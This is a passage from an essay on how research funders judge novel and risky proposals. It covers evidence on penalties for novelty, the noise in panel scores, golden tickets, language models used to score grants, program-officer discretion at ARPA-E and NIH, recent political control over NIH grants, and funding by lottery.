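European studies have mostly looked at applicants rather than at their proposals. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022), in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, examined the ERC, which began with an explicit aim of funding high-risk, high-gain research. Applicants who had written highly novel papers were less likely to win a grant than those who had not. This was true even among the most cited researchers, so the penalty does not arise only because novel papers take longer to collect citations. It was larger for early-career applicants, though those at top institutions escaped it. Panels may be more willing to accept unusual work when it is backed by a strong reputation.

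Rejection by the ERC also seems to have influenced applicants' later research. After the decision, early-career winners produced more novel work relative to the losers, partly because the losers cut back on highly novel research. Senior applicants showed no such effect. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously interpret the cutback as a "lesson learned" that risk is not rewarded. If they are right, even a small penalty in selection could have a larger effect on science, because rejected applicants far outnumber successful ones and many will apply again.

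The Swiss National Science Foundation's Sinergia program supports collaborative research across disciplines and seeks breakthroughs. Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2021) found that scientists with a more novel record were more likely to apply to it. The program's description attracted the intended applicants, but Ke and colleagues report that they received lower ratings and were less likely to win. In France, Lanoë (2019) found that such scientists applied more often to programs for new research areas but were no more likely than others to win, so these programs failed to favor novelty but did not penalize it.

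None of this shows what the panels thought of novelty in the proposals themselves, because a scientist's proposal may be more cautious or more adventurous than their past work.

### Why the results on novelty conflict

Some of the conflict is about how new an idea is. Packalen and Bhattacharya, who dated the ideas in biomedical papers, found that NIH has come to favor ideas of middling age. Stephan and Franzoni explain that since the 2000s the share of papers with NIH support has been highest for such ideas, which was not so in the 1990s. Franzoni and Veugelers put the favored age at seven to ten years. The Harvard experiment also found that the most novel proposals fared worst. Both results are what one would expect if reviewers like moderate novelty but distrust high novelty.

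The definitions of novelty also differ. In the Harvard experiment, a pair of keywords was new if nobody had yet published it. In Azoulay and Greenblatt's study, the pair could be up to three years old, so other laboratories might already have shown that the combination worked. Reviewers in the Harvard experiment therefore had to take much more on trust.

Timing also affects how risky an idea looks to a panel. A panel reviewing a new proposal has only the applicant's promises and some early data, while a panel reviewing a renewal can see what the first grant produced, so an idea that looked reckless when first proposed can look impressive at renewal.

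A bias against novelty in the first funding decision can even make novelty look like an advantage at renewal. Suppose 100 novel and 100 conventional proposals are equally good as groups, but a biased panel funds only the best 10 novel ones and the best 20 conventional ones. The funded novel projects will then be better on average, and a fair panel would renew a larger share of them five years later. Azoulay and Greenblatt's sample starts after the first decision, so their finding that novelty helps at renewal is compatible with a penalty on novelty in that first decision.

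### The case for marking down risk

Speakers at a US National Academies workshop complained that research systems too often reward predictability and short-term output (Neely, 2026, *National Academies Workshop on Disruptive Innovation*). Not everyone who has sat on a review panel thinks panels defend the status quo. Wiley, in *Peer Review Isn't Perfect*, recalls that an NIH panel had twice rejected a famous scientist's application without scoring it. The first reviews focused on whether his approach was technically feasible. Reviewers who raise such doubts are doing what the funder asked, although the rejection may look timid to outsiders.

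Overconfidence, for which Azoulay and Greenblatt cite research on the benefits that cancer researchers expect from large trials, also gives reviewers a statistical reason to mark down risk. They should trust a claim less when they have less evidence to check it against. A simple rule for doing so is

estimated value = average + *w* × (claimed value − average)

where *w* runs from 0, for a claim that carries no information, to 1, for one that is fully reliable. Suppose that the average proposal is worth 5 and two applicants each claim a value of 10. If one builds on a tested method and *w* is 0.8, the estimate is 9. If the other relies on an untested method and *w* is 0.4, the estimate is 7. The reviewer prefers the tested method, even though she has no dislike of risk and both claims are equally large.

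Panels may also be right about some kinds of risk. Franzoni and Veugelers cite Hill and colleagues (2025), who found that the impact of scientists' research falls steeply as they move further from their previous work. A panel that hesitates to renew an investigator who has changed direction could therefore be forecasting accurately. Many novel or risky proposals also have little potential, so a more open process might fund more of these along with the breakthroughs.

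Still, the argument from overconfidence justifies marking down novel and risky proposals only enough to correct for that overconfidence. A group of proposals with low average impact can also include a few large successes, which a panel will undervalue if it looks only at the typical outcome.

### How to tell whether the penalty is too large

Azoulay and Greenblatt tested whether the penalty is heavier for new investigators and novel research, and got mixed results. Each rise of ten percentage points in the share of keyword pairs new to the investigator was associated with a renewal rate 1.6 points lower for less novel grants and 2.5 points lower for more novel ones. But novelty made no clear difference to the penalty for disruption, and the difference in the penalty for citation spread disappeared when they compared the most novel quarter of grants with the rest. They accordingly worded the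 revised abstract more carefully than the original, describing the penalty as sharper for new investigators but saying only that it "tends to be" sharper for novel research.

A heavier penalty in these cases is not necessarily a mistake. The reasoning about overconfidence implies that reviewers should discount a newcomer's claims more, because they have less to check them against. The best argument against the heavier penalty is that a funder can learn from a first grant. Suppose an established scientist reliably produces work worth 10 per grant, while a newcomer is equally likely to be someone who always produces 0 or someone who always produces 20. The expected value of a single grant is the same for both. Over two rounds, the established scientist produces 20. If the funder starts with the newcomer and switches to the established scientist after a failure, it can expect 10 from the first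 round and 15 from the second, or 25 in total. This advantage depends on seeing within one grant whether the newcomer is any good. It is largest at the first application, because by renewal, the stage Azoulay and Greenblatt observed, the funder has already learned part of what it wanted to know.

They also examined what the renewed grants achieved, using an idea from Gary Becker's economics of discrimination. If panels hold risky grants to a higher standard, those that pass should turn out better than safe ones. Papers from the renewed grants with the widest citation spread received about 46% more citations in patents than those from the middle group, and papers from the most disruptive grants received more than twice as many. After adjustment for output, the advantage for citation spread disappeared and the advantage for disruption fell to about 55%.

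These comparisons use averages, which can mislead even when a panel holds every grant to the same standard. For example, a panel might renew every grant it expects to be worth at least 5. If the safe grants above that bar are worth 5 and 7, and the risky ones 5 and 25, the safe grants average 6 and the risky ones 15. Comparing the weakest risky grant the panel accepted with the weakest safe one would better show whether the standard differed. The patents also cite the same papers that Azoulay and Greenblatt used to measure risk, so a single celebrated paper can raise both a grant's score for citation spread and its patent count.

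A funder could test more directly whether the penalty is too large by funding a random sample of the risky proposals it had narrowly rejected and comparing them with the safer proposals that narrowly won. The penalty would be too large if the rejected proposals turned out to be worth more on average, counting failures and allowing enough time for late recognition. Azoulay (2023) has urged NIH to move in this direction by analyzing its records of unfunded applications, helping to validate measures of risk, and running randomized trials of changes to peer review.

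Such a trial would have to be big because breakthroughs are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between breakthrough rates of 5% and 10% at the usual significance threshold, a funder would need about 430 grants in each group. NIH makes enough awards each year for this, but the ERC's 2027 Starting Grant round would not fill even one group.

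## How reliable panel scores are and how they are combined

A panel with no bias against risk can still reject the wrong proposals, because scores depend partly on who the reviewers are. This noise also limits how much a funder can do to counter reviewers' caution. Some reformers want funders to back proposals that divide a panel, since one enthusiastic reviewer may have noticed something the others missed. That can only work if disagreement between reviewers partly reflects the merits of the proposal and isn't just noise.

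### How much depends on who reviews

In the simplest model, each score is the proposal's quality plus a random error. If reviewers' errors are independent and have a standard deviation of *s*, the error in the average of *n* scores has a standard deviation of *s*/√*n*. With three reviewers and an *s* of 1 point, this is 0.58 points. A proposal whose quality is 2 points above the funding line will almost never score below the line on average, but one that is 0.1 points above will score below it 43% of the time.

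When money is tight, the funding threshold falls among the best proposals, where reviewers agree least. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (Gallo et al., 2016) applied a hypothetical funding threshold to reviewers' scores. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application passed the threshold for 81–82% of the poorer applications, but for only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones.

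Graves and colleagues (2011) estimated how much luck this adds to real decisions. They simulated alternative panels for 2,705 Australian applications by resampling the scores that panel members had given. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) reports that 59% of the 620 funded applications lost in some of the simulations, and only 9% of all applications won every time. The 59% includes grants that lost only rarely, so it makes luck look more important than it was.

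Pier and colleagues (2018) closely imitated NIH's review process, using real proposals and experienced NIH reviewers, and found that the reviewers agreed little about the same applications. Agreement varies between funders. One common measure, the intraclass correlation, is the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between proposals rather than between reviewers. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites values of 0.18 to 0.37 for nine programs at the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports much higher agreement among reviewers for the European Union's Marie Curie grants.

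Adding reviewers reduces noise, but slowly. If the scores of two reviewers have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* reviewers and the average of another *n* should have a correlation of

*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.24 between reviewers' scores for British proposals. At that level, the average scores of two groups of three reviewers would correlate at 0.49, and those of two groups of ten at 0.76.

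Discussion is not a reliable substitute for more reviewers. Wang describes an experiment in which two panels scored the same 65 proposals. The panels' scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' scores before it. In another experiment, discussion increased agreement within panels but reduced it between them. Choosing reviewers differently may not help much either. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that most of the factors tested, including reviewers' experience and expertise, had little effect on agreement.

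### Whether scores predict results

Reviewers can agree with each other and still be wrong about which research will succeed. Li and Agha (2015) compared scores with citations for more than 130,000 funded NIH grants. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations, even after they adjusted for the applicant's record.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the 102,740 of these grants that had ranked in roughly the top fifth of applications. Within that group, scores were poor at separating productive grants from unproductive ones. The two results are compatible because, in a sample this large, a small difference in averages is easy to detect even if the outcomes of well-scored and badly scored grants overlap almost completely. The reanalysis also left out the worst-scored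 grants, where scores may be more informative. Its narrower range is more relevant to NIH today, which now funds about one application in eight.

Another analysis, of 6,873 grants from NIH's heart, lung and blood institute, found that scores barely predicted which grants would lead to a paper in the top tenth by citations. When a grant that led to such a paper was compared with one that did not, the first had the better score 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

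A weakness of all these studies is that they observe results only for funded work. If scores and later success both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5 across all applications, the correlation among the top 10% by score is only about 0.23, because the scores in that group are so similar. A weak correlation among winners therefore shows that panels cannot rank good proposals finely, but they may still be able to tell good proposals from bad ones. *Factors influencing the scientific performance of Momentum grant holders* found almost no correlation between scores and later publications in 117 research groups, but all of these groups had won funding.

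A temporary increase in NIH's budget under the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act allowed a more direct test. The same heart, lung and blood institute funded 165 grants that would normally have missed its funding line, alongside 458 that met it. Wang reports that the two groups had similar citation impact per million dollars. The comparison was too imprecise to prove that they were equally good, and staff had chosen which lower-ranked proposals to fund. Still, the results give no sign that funding lower-ranked proposals wasted money.

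### Rules for combining scores

Most funders rank proposals by their average score, but the same scores can produce other winners. In this example three reviewers score each proposal, and higher is better:

| Proposal | Scores | Mean | Highest | Variance | Gap between top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5, 5, 1 | 3.67 | 5 | 3.56 | 0 |
| C | 5, 2, 2 | 3.00 | 5 | 2.00 | 3 |

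The mean favors A, which has no strong supporters or opponents. Ranking by the highest score ties B and C ahead of A. Variance favors B, but it would rank a proposal with scores of 1, 1 and 5 just as high, because it doesn't distinguish a lone critic from a lone supporter. The gap between the top two scores favors C, the only proposal with a lone supporter. A golden ticket, which lets one reviewer get a proposal funded even if the rest of the panel would reject it, could get B or C funded. The outcome depends on the reviewer's choice as well as the scores, since a reviewer who gave several high scores must choose among those proposals.

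### How scientists weigh disagreement

In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader asked biomedical scientists how they would combine scores. The 313 participants in their main experiment saw real NIH project titles and abstracts with 30 invented reviewer scores for each, along with the average and spread. They ranked four projects at a time by priority for funding, in four rounds. The researchers then estimated

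probability of choosing a project = *F*(*a* + *b*₁ × mean + *b*₂ × variance)

where *F* is a curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. If scientists cared only about the average, *b*₂ would be zero. It was positive. Raising the variance by one standard deviation made a project 1.8 percentage points more likely to be chosen, compared with 18 points for the same increase in the mean. Participants would accept an average 0.1 points lower in return for one more unit of variance. At that rate B's score in the table rises from 3.67 to 4.02, just enough to beat A.

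The scientists did not favor projects whose scores split into two opposing groups. Their preference for projects with disputed scores was stronger when a project was close to their own field and almost vanished when it was distant. In a second experiment, 250 other scientists chose four projects to fund, then learned they could afford only three. The project they dropped tended to have more disputed scores than the ones they kept. When the budget grew instead, they did not add disputed projects.

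Carson and colleagues also found that a very low score hurt a project about as much as a very high one helped it, whereas the evaluators studied by Lane and colleagues reacted more strongly to low scores. Lane's evaluators were revising their own judgments, while Carson's participants acted as funders looking at a whole set of scores. The comparison suggests that a funder may be able to counteract reviewers' negativity by changing how it combines their scores.

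The participants' preferences would have changed about 5% of funding decisions when applied to four sets of real or simulated scores, or 10% using the preferences of those closest to a project's field. But only 9.2% of the scientists contacted completed either experiment, and all had previously won NIH grants. Displaying the spread of scores may also have drawn their attention to it. Most importantly, these are only preferences, and scientists could be wrong that disputed projects are better. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* (Barnett, Glisson and Gallo, 2018) found no link between disagreement and citations among 227 funded applications, but many applications with only one enthusiastic reviewer were probably among the 1,836 that were rejected and so not analyzed.

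### A test on rejected conference papers

The International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine-learning conference, publishes its reviewers' scores even for papers it rejects. Wang examined 10,625 papers rejected between 2017 and 2024, excluding 2020, and asked which the conference should have accepted if it had had more places.

For each year, Wang ranked the rejected papers under several rules and selected the top papers under each, equal in number to 10% of the papers accepted, for a total of 686. The rule meant to imitate a golden ticket used the gap between a paper's two highest scores, adjusted for its average score and number of reviewers. The outcome was a paper's citation percentile after two years among that year's submissions. The table compares each rule with choosing at random from the same rejected papers.

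| Selection rule | Gain over random choice (percentile points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Panel mean | +6.63 | 4.11 to 8.66 |
| Highest score | +5.61 | 3.59 to 8.47 |
| Score variance | +1.91 | −0.26 to 4.29 |
| One strong supporter | −1.12 | −3.58 to 1.02 |

Papers selected by mean panel score therefore ranked 7.75 percentile points higher than those selected for having one strong supporter, with an interval of 4.35 to 11.09. The gap was wider in the other periods and citation windows that Wang examined. Selecting for one strong supporter did about as well as selecting at random, with a difference of no more than 5 points in either direction. With half as many places, the estimate was too imprecise to establish this.

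The highest score did well mainly because papers with a high top score tend to have a high average, and its advantage disappeared after adjustment for the average. Wang also paired papers with the same year, average score and number of reviewers, such that only one paper in each pair had a score at or above the estimated acceptance threshold. In the 698 pairs with citation data for both papers, the difference was 0.17 points, with an interval from −2.60 to 2.76. Variance outperformed the strong-supporter rule by 3.02 points, but the mean outperformed variance by 4.72.

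Missing data weaken these results somewhat. Wang could trace later citations for only 69.8% of the rejected papers, and for little more than half of those from 2023 and 2024. The pattern held under three assumptions about the missing papers, but the most extreme assumptions could overturn it. Wang also set the 5-point margin after seeing preliminary results.

The larger doubt is whether evidence from rejected papers applies to rejected grant proposals. Reviewers of a paper can see the results, so most of the risk that the research will fail has already passed. Grant reviewers must judge that risk in advance, when a lone supporter's private knowledge might be most valuable. Rejection may also stop a project from ever happening, whereas a rejected paper can be published elsewhere. Finally, a two-year citation count may miss the value a supporter saw, because novel work often takes years to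 collect citations.

Average citation percentile is also a poor measure of breakthroughs. Suppose golden tickets turned one in fifty selected papers from a median paper into the most cited of its year. The average percentile would rise by only one point, well within Wang's margin for calling two rules equivalent. Yet a funder might consider that one paper enough to justify the scheme.

Reviewers can also give high scores much more freely than golden tickets. By Wang's estimate, 61.9% of the rejected papers had at least one score at or above the acceptance threshold. Reviewers who could save only one proposal would have to choose among their favorites and might draw on knowledge that their scores do not show. Wang's study is therefore good evidence against accepting proposals automatically on the strength of one high score, but weaker evidence against real golden tickets. It also gives funders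 a sensible benchmark, which is that a proposal funded by a golden ticket has to do better than the next proposal in the ranking, since that proposal could have had the award instead.

### Golden tickets in use

Since 2017, Villum Fonden, a private Danish foundation, has given each reviewer in its Villum Experiment program a golden ticket, which they can use to guarantee funding for one proposal per round. The published study of the scheme used interviews and surveys to learn how grantees perceive risk, so it cannot show whether the proposals funded by golden ticket did better than the runners-up would have done.

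NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) proposed a metascience unit that would test golden tickets "to make bolder bets on novel ideas". The agency's acting head confirmed in a September letter, *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026), that NSF will experiment with them and develop new measures of novelty. The new Office of Metascience is part of the director's office and promises to publish its experiments and findings (NSF, *Office of Metascience (OD/OMS)*).

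Some researchers doubt the agency's motives. In *Researchers Skeptical of NSF Metascience Plan* (Zhang, 2026), Mary Feeney, a former NSF program director, says such an office has to be independent, trusted and free of any hidden political agenda. The same budget request would also cut NSF's funding by 54% and its research grants from 5,800 in 2025 to 2,100, according to *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF* (Zhang, 2026), though Congress rejected a similar cut the year before. If NSF's reviewers behave like Carson's participants, a cut of that size would make them less willing to back disputed proposals.

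NSF could test golden tickets fairly by giving each panel an extra award and randomly assigning it to either a reviewer's golden-ticket pick or the next proposal in the ranking. Program officers with discretion may already do something similar, since those at ARPA-E, the US energy research agency, tend to favor proposals that reviewers disagree about. Other funders respond to noise in panel scores by drawing lots among proposals near the funding cutoff.

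### Language models as reviewers

Language models could supply extra scores cheaply, and Thelwall and colleagues tested six of them on 2,267 proposals to two British research councils. Google's mid-sized Gemma 3 27B performed best. The researchers averaged ten of its scores for each proposal, varying the wording of the instructions each time. Its rankings correlated at 0.26 with reviewers' average scores and at 0.19 with individual reviewers' scores, not far below the 0.24 correlation between individual reviewers.

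The model was worse at matching the scores of funding panel members. Its scores had a correlation of 0.14 with theirs, compared with 0.38 between members. Panel members had all seen the same outside reviews before scoring, which probably raised their agreement with each other. The model had only two sections of each proposal and no reviews. Confidentiality rules limited the researchers to models that could run offline, so more capable ones might do better. In a smaller test on 142 Swedish medical proposals from 1994, the same model achieved a correlation of 0.33 using only titles and summaries, and 0.24 using full texts.

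Thelwall and colleagues suggest that models could replace one human reviewer or help identify the weakest proposals. The Spanish funder La Caixa already uses them to flag weak proposals, which a human checks quickly before rejection. But these tests measure agreement with reviewers, not whether a model can predict good research, and a model that reproduced reviewers' scores perfectly would also reproduce any bias they have against novelty. Averaging repeated scores from one model removes only the random part of its error. If a funder used the same model for every proposal, any bias the model had toward familiar topics would affect the whole portfolio, whereas the individual biases of many human reviewers partly cancel out.

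## What happens when program officers decide

A funder can also collect reviewers' scores and then let a program officer decide how far to follow them. ARPA-E, the US energy research agency, has done this since 2009. It took the idea from DARPA, where program managers can award money without asking outside reviewers. Because ARPA-E does ask them, its records contain both the reviewers' opinions and the agency's choices. Goldstein and Kearney (2024) used these records in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, which they describe as the first quantitative study of how discretion changes a funder's portfolio.

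### How ARPA-E chooses projects

ARPA-E's program officers, called program directors, are technical experts who serve three-year terms and cannot expect a career at the agency. Each designs a program around a technical target. One program from 2010 sought electric-car batteries that would store over 200 watt-hours per kilogram and cost at most $250 per kilowatt-hour. Lithium-ion systems typically cost $800 to $1,200 per kilowatt-hour at the time. Applicants first send short concept papers. Outside experts review these, and the agency then encourages some applicants to write full proposals. Another set of experts comments on the full proposals and scores them from 1 to 5, with 5 the best, and applicants can reply to the criticism. The program director reads all of this and recommends projects to the head of the agency, who nearly always agrees.

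Goldstein and Kearney analyzed 1,216 full proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which the agency selected 31%. To find out how often directors departed from the reviewers' ranking, they compared the winners in each program with the same number of proposals that had the best average scores. In the battery program, for example, the director chose 9 of 74 proposals, so any winner outside the top nine counted as a departure. Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% were departures. The share was 52% when they ranked proposals by their lowest score and 47% when they used the highest. If directors had ignored the scores entirely, the share would have been close to 69%, the overall rejection rate.

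When two proposals had the same average score, directors tended to prefer the one reviewers disagreed about more. The estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in disagreement raised a proposal's chance of selection by about 6 percentage points, compared with 17 points for the same increase in the average score. In *Choose Your Moments*, the survey experiment with biomedical scientists, the corresponding figures were 1.8 and 18 points. ARPA-E's directors therefore seem to have given disagreement more weight than the scientists did, although the two studies measured it differently.

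The directors mostly agreed with the majority of reviewers and overlooked a lone critic. A high top score helped a proposal and a low bottom score hardly hurt it, but the median score also had a strong effect. Of the three proposals compared earlier, directors with these preferences would favor the one with scores of 5, 5 and 1 over the ones with 4, 4 and 4 or 5, 2 and 2. Wang's finding that a lone supporter is a poor guide to rejected conference papers is therefore weak evidence against their choices. The effect of disagreement is less certain than the effect of a high top score, since it lost statistical significance when Goldstein and Kearney left out proposals with fewer than three reviews.

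Directors also seemed to favor proposals that reviewers called "creative". Among proposals with three reviewers and the same average score, those with one use of the word were about 13 percentage points more likely to be selected. But the word appeared in only 2% of reviews, and Goldstein and Kearney tested fifteen words, so this could be a coincidence. "Innovative" and "novel" had no clear effect after accounting for the average score. The evidence that directors favor disputed proposals is therefore stronger than the evidence that they favor novel ones.

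Discretion may also increase topic diversity. In interviews, ARPA-E staff said they like to fund several routes to the same target, and the agency's battery program backed new anode materials, new manufacturing processes and batteries without lithium. A director can plan such a mix because they see every proposal and can pass over a fifth version of a popular design. Most reviewers see only a handful of proposals, so a reviewer with a golden ticket could not do the same.

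### Did the directors choose better?

Goldstein and Kearney compared the projects that won despite low scores with the other winners. They checked whether each project had led to a publication, a patent application or some progress toward the market, such as private investment or a new company. About three-quarters of all projects had achieved at least one of these. Projects with low average scores were 4 percentage points more likely to have done so, but the margin of error runs from roughly 10 points less likely to 18 points more likely. In two of the fifteen comparisons, the low-scoring projects did clearly worse. Projects with a low minimum score were 14 points less likely to produce a patent application and 11 points less likely to produce any of the results measured, but one or two such differences among fifteen could easily arise by chance.

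Even a precise finding of equal performance would not show whether the directors had good judgment, because the study has no results for the high-scoring proposals they turned down. Suppose a director with money for ten projects funds five of the reviewers' top ten and five from further down the ranking, and 40% of each group succeed, for four successes in total. If the five rejected high scorers would have succeeded 20% of the time, following the ranking would have produced three successes, and the director improved on it. If they would have succeeded 60% of the time, the ranking would have produced five, and the director did harm. The funded projects would have the same results in both cases, and also if neither the director nor the reviewers could predict success at all.

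The measures are also short-term. The oldest projects had begun only six years before the study ended, while a new energy technology may take decades to matter. If directors chose riskier projects, much of the benefit would come from a few large successes, which a count of projects with at least one patent application would miss. Directors also manage the projects they select, and good management could make up for poor selection.

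Goldstein and Kearney disclose that their analysis began as consulting work for a National Academies study of ARPA-E, and that Kearney is an investor with a firm that supports some companies the agency has funded. They report the unfavorable comparisons and acknowledge that results for rejected proposals are missing, which is reassuring. But the proposals are confidential, so checking the work would require the agency's cooperation.

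### Fellowships at NIH

Ginther and Heggeness (2020), in *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, studied 14,276 applicants for NIH postdoctoral fellowships between 1996 and 2008, including those whom staff passed over, and followed their later NIH applications and grants through 2015. Reviewers score these applications, but program officers then argue for the ones that best fit their institute's priorities, and the institute's director or a delegate decides. Only about one applicant in ten was in a funding round that followed the scores strictly.

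For each round, Ginther and Heggeness counted the fellowships awarded and drew an imaginary funding line at that number in the peer-review ranking. They called applicants "reached" if they won from below the line and "skipped" if they lost from above it. Among applicants similar in age, sex, degree, field and other characteristics, those reached were 5.1 percentage points less likely than those skipped to win an NIH research grant later, despite having held the fellowship. Ginther and Heggeness conclude that peer reviewers identify future scientists better than staff do.

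The size of this gap is doubtful because the other estimates do not fit it well. Compared with applicants who won in score order, reached applicants were 5.0 percentage points less likely to get a later research grant and skipped applicants were 5.1 points less likely, which implies that the two groups did about equally well. Each comparison matches different people, so the numbers need not add up exactly, but the mismatch is as large as the main result. The general conclusion probably still holds, because if the fellowship helps a career at all, skipped applicants who did equally well without it must have been more promising to begin with.

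The outcome measure also favors peer review. NIH panels score applications for research grants too, so the study partly tests whether one NIH panel can predict what another will like. A fellow who moved into industry and developed a drug would count as a failure. Some skipped applicants may have turned the fellowship down for a better offer, which would make the staff look worse at choosing than they were.

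The applicants most likely to succeed also may not be the ones a fellowship would help most. Reached applicants were 7 to 8 percentage points more likely to win later grants than unfunded applicants below the line. Skipped applicants were about 5 points less likely to win them than applicants funded in score order. These differences are rough estimates of how much the fellowship helped the first group and would have helped the second, and they suggest that reached applicants benefited at least as much as skipped applicants would have. A funder that wanted to keep more young scientists in research could reasonably have made the same choices.

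### Why the two studies differ

The ARPA-E and NIH results may not conflict. The ARPA-E study compared high and low scorers who had all won funding. The equivalent comparison at NIH is between applicants funded out of score order and those funded in score order, and that gap was 5 points. The ARPA-E estimates are so imprecise that a gap at least that large could exist there too.

There are also reasons to expect discretion to work better at ARPA-E. Its directors choose projects that serve a target they set themselves, in a field they know well. NIH staff chose early-career researchers, and may have known little about them that the reviewers did not. ARPA-E also hires directors for a few years and encourages them to take risks, while program officers at NIH have to promote their institute's priorities and persuade colleagues in a meeting. Ginther and Heggeness say NIH institutes used so much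 discretion partly because fellowships cost about $60,000 each, so a mistake was cheap.

NIH staff may also have been pursuing aims that later grants do not measure. In an August webinar (NIH, 2026), Nora Volkow, director of its drug abuse institute, said the institute often departs from the ranking because many applications with excellent scores proposed essentially what it had funded for years, and because researchers complained that review panels were too conservative. A program officer who passes over a high-scoring application for familiar work might make the institute's portfolio more diverse but lower the average success of its fellows or grantees.

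### Misuse and political control

An official who can rescue an unusual proposal can also favor a friend, follow a fashion or give in to pressure from a superior. A ranking by outside reviewers makes this harder, because any departure from it is visible. Discretion also gives applicants a reason to court officials. At the webinar, NIH leaders warned applicants not to lobby program staff, but also said that those who never consult them may be less likely to succeed. That could favor well-connected scientists, even if every official is honest.

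NIH has moved quickly to give officials more discretion over grants. On 7 August 2025, President Trump ordered senior officials not to "routinely defer" to peer reviewers and allowed political appointees to cancel grants that did not fit agency priorities, according to KFF Health News' *Changes at NIH Give Political Appointees Greater Power*. In November, NIH (2025) adopted the "unified" funding strategy that ended paylines. Before then, even institutes that were free to depart from the reviewers' ranking did so for fewer than 5% of grants, according to a former head of NIH's review center.

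NIH's scientific case for the change is reasonable. Jon Lorsch, who oversees its outside grants, argued at the webinar that an average score hides disagreement among reviewers. Volkow added that her institute, like the heart, lung and blood institute, had used stimulus money to fund applications that narrowly missed the cutoff, and found that their results were no different from those of applications funded as usual. Under the strategy, institute directors still make the final decisions, and Volkow said that her staff must justify any plan to fund an application with a poor score. Lorsch called the strategy "an NIH-developed approach", but the policy's sentence forbidding paylines has a footnote linking to the president's order.

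Other changes have given more power to officials above the institutes. NOTUS's *‘Graveyard for Grants’* reports that in May 2026, NIH leaders circulated a flowchart adding two checks for awards that senior staff had already approved, one by NIH's central grants office and one by a counselor at its parent department. About 8% of new awards were waiting two to seven weeks at this stage. Officials had questioned words such as "diverse" and "structural" in some of them. A department spokeswoman denied that political appointees review grants at any stage and called the central office's review a longstanding practice.

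In the same month, the White House budget office proposed a rule that would give political appointees the final say on research grants across the government (Vergano 2026, *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say*). Congress temporarily blocked the rule in September, and it was still a proposal in early December (McLean 2026, *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say*). The White House also planned a board, including the budget director and the head of NIH, that would have had to approve NIH grants unanimously (Rosenberg 2026, *Collins Warns Trump Admin Against NIH Funding Shakeup*). The White House backed off after senators from both parties objected, but the plan could return in another form (Lim, Everett and Talcott 2026, *Trump administration backing off NIH grant order amid pushback*).

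These layers of approval can only stop or delay decisions already made, whereas an ARPA-E director can fund a proposal that reviewers disliked. Staff who expect such checks may also try to avoid trouble in advance. One program officer told KFF Health News that they had removed the phrase "climate change" from a proposal about hot weather and kidney disease to prevent further delays. If applicants do the same, some topics could disappear from proposals before anyone reviews them.

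Institute directors may also be less able to resist pressure than the formal rules suggest. In *Statement of Dr. Elizabeth Ginexi, Ph.D* (2026), Ginexi, a former NIH program official and a strong critic of the changes, told Congress that 13 of NIH's 27 institutes and centers had no permanent leader, and that most of their advisory councils had less than half of their members. Harold Varmus, a former NIH director, told KFF Health News that an early memo on the new approach was not very disturbing "in the light of usual practice", but that he worried about how the current administration might use it.

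The evidence on these changes so far consists mostly of official documents, internal figures and staff accounts, many of them anonymous. It shows delays and more control from above, but does not show whether NIH's new grants differ from the old ones in novelty or diversity.

### When discretion is likely to help

The contrast between ARPA-E and NIH suggests some conditions under which discretion widens a portfolio, although no study has tested them separately. One is that several people can each say yes. Suppose five officials each have a 20% chance of liking an unusual proposal, independently of one another. If any of them can fund it, its chance of funding is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 67%. If all five must agree, its chance is 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.03%. The first rule also lets through more bad proposals, so it depends on officials who know their field, and it will do little for diversity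 if those officials all think alike. A funder can limit the cost of mistakes by keeping grants small, as NSF does with its exploratory grants.

Limited terms help too, if Goldstein and Kearney are right that directors who can't stay long at an agency have less reason to play safe. But these directors will soon need jobs in the field they fund, so agencies need strict rules on conflicts of interest. ARPA-E gives a proposal to another director when the first has a conflict.

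Independent reviews, kept on record, make it possible to check how officials use their power, and both studies relied on such records. NIH's recent changes partly work against this, and against its own argument that staff should use everything reviewers tell them. Because of a flood of applications, NIH has temporarily replaced the narrative accounts of panel discussions in its review summaries with a sentence on how far members agreed and a list of the main points. If NIH also hides final scores from its staff, as it has proposed, an official could unknowingly pick the weakest application in the top category over the strongest. It would be better to record the scores, the official's reasons for each exception and the later results of those passed over. Ginther and Heggeness suggest a trial comparing unrestricted discretion with discretion under written rules and an audit trail.

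Discretion is also easier to judge when the mission is clear. Anyone can check whether a battery costs less than $250 per kilowatt-hour. NIH's strategy gives institutes so many factors to weigh, from scientific merit to geography, that an official could defend almost any decision by citing one of them. Goldstein and Kearney caution that ARPA-E's approach may not suit agencies without a similar mission, a group that probably includes many funders of basic research.

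## Drawing lots among good proposals

A funder can also leave part of the decision to chance. The Health Research Council of New Zealand began doing this in 2013. The Volkswagen Foundation (a private German funder), the Swiss National Science Foundation, the Austrian Science Fund (FWF) and the British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, have since tried it in some of their programs. Their methods differ, and *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) calls current procedures "ad hoc".

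### How a draw works

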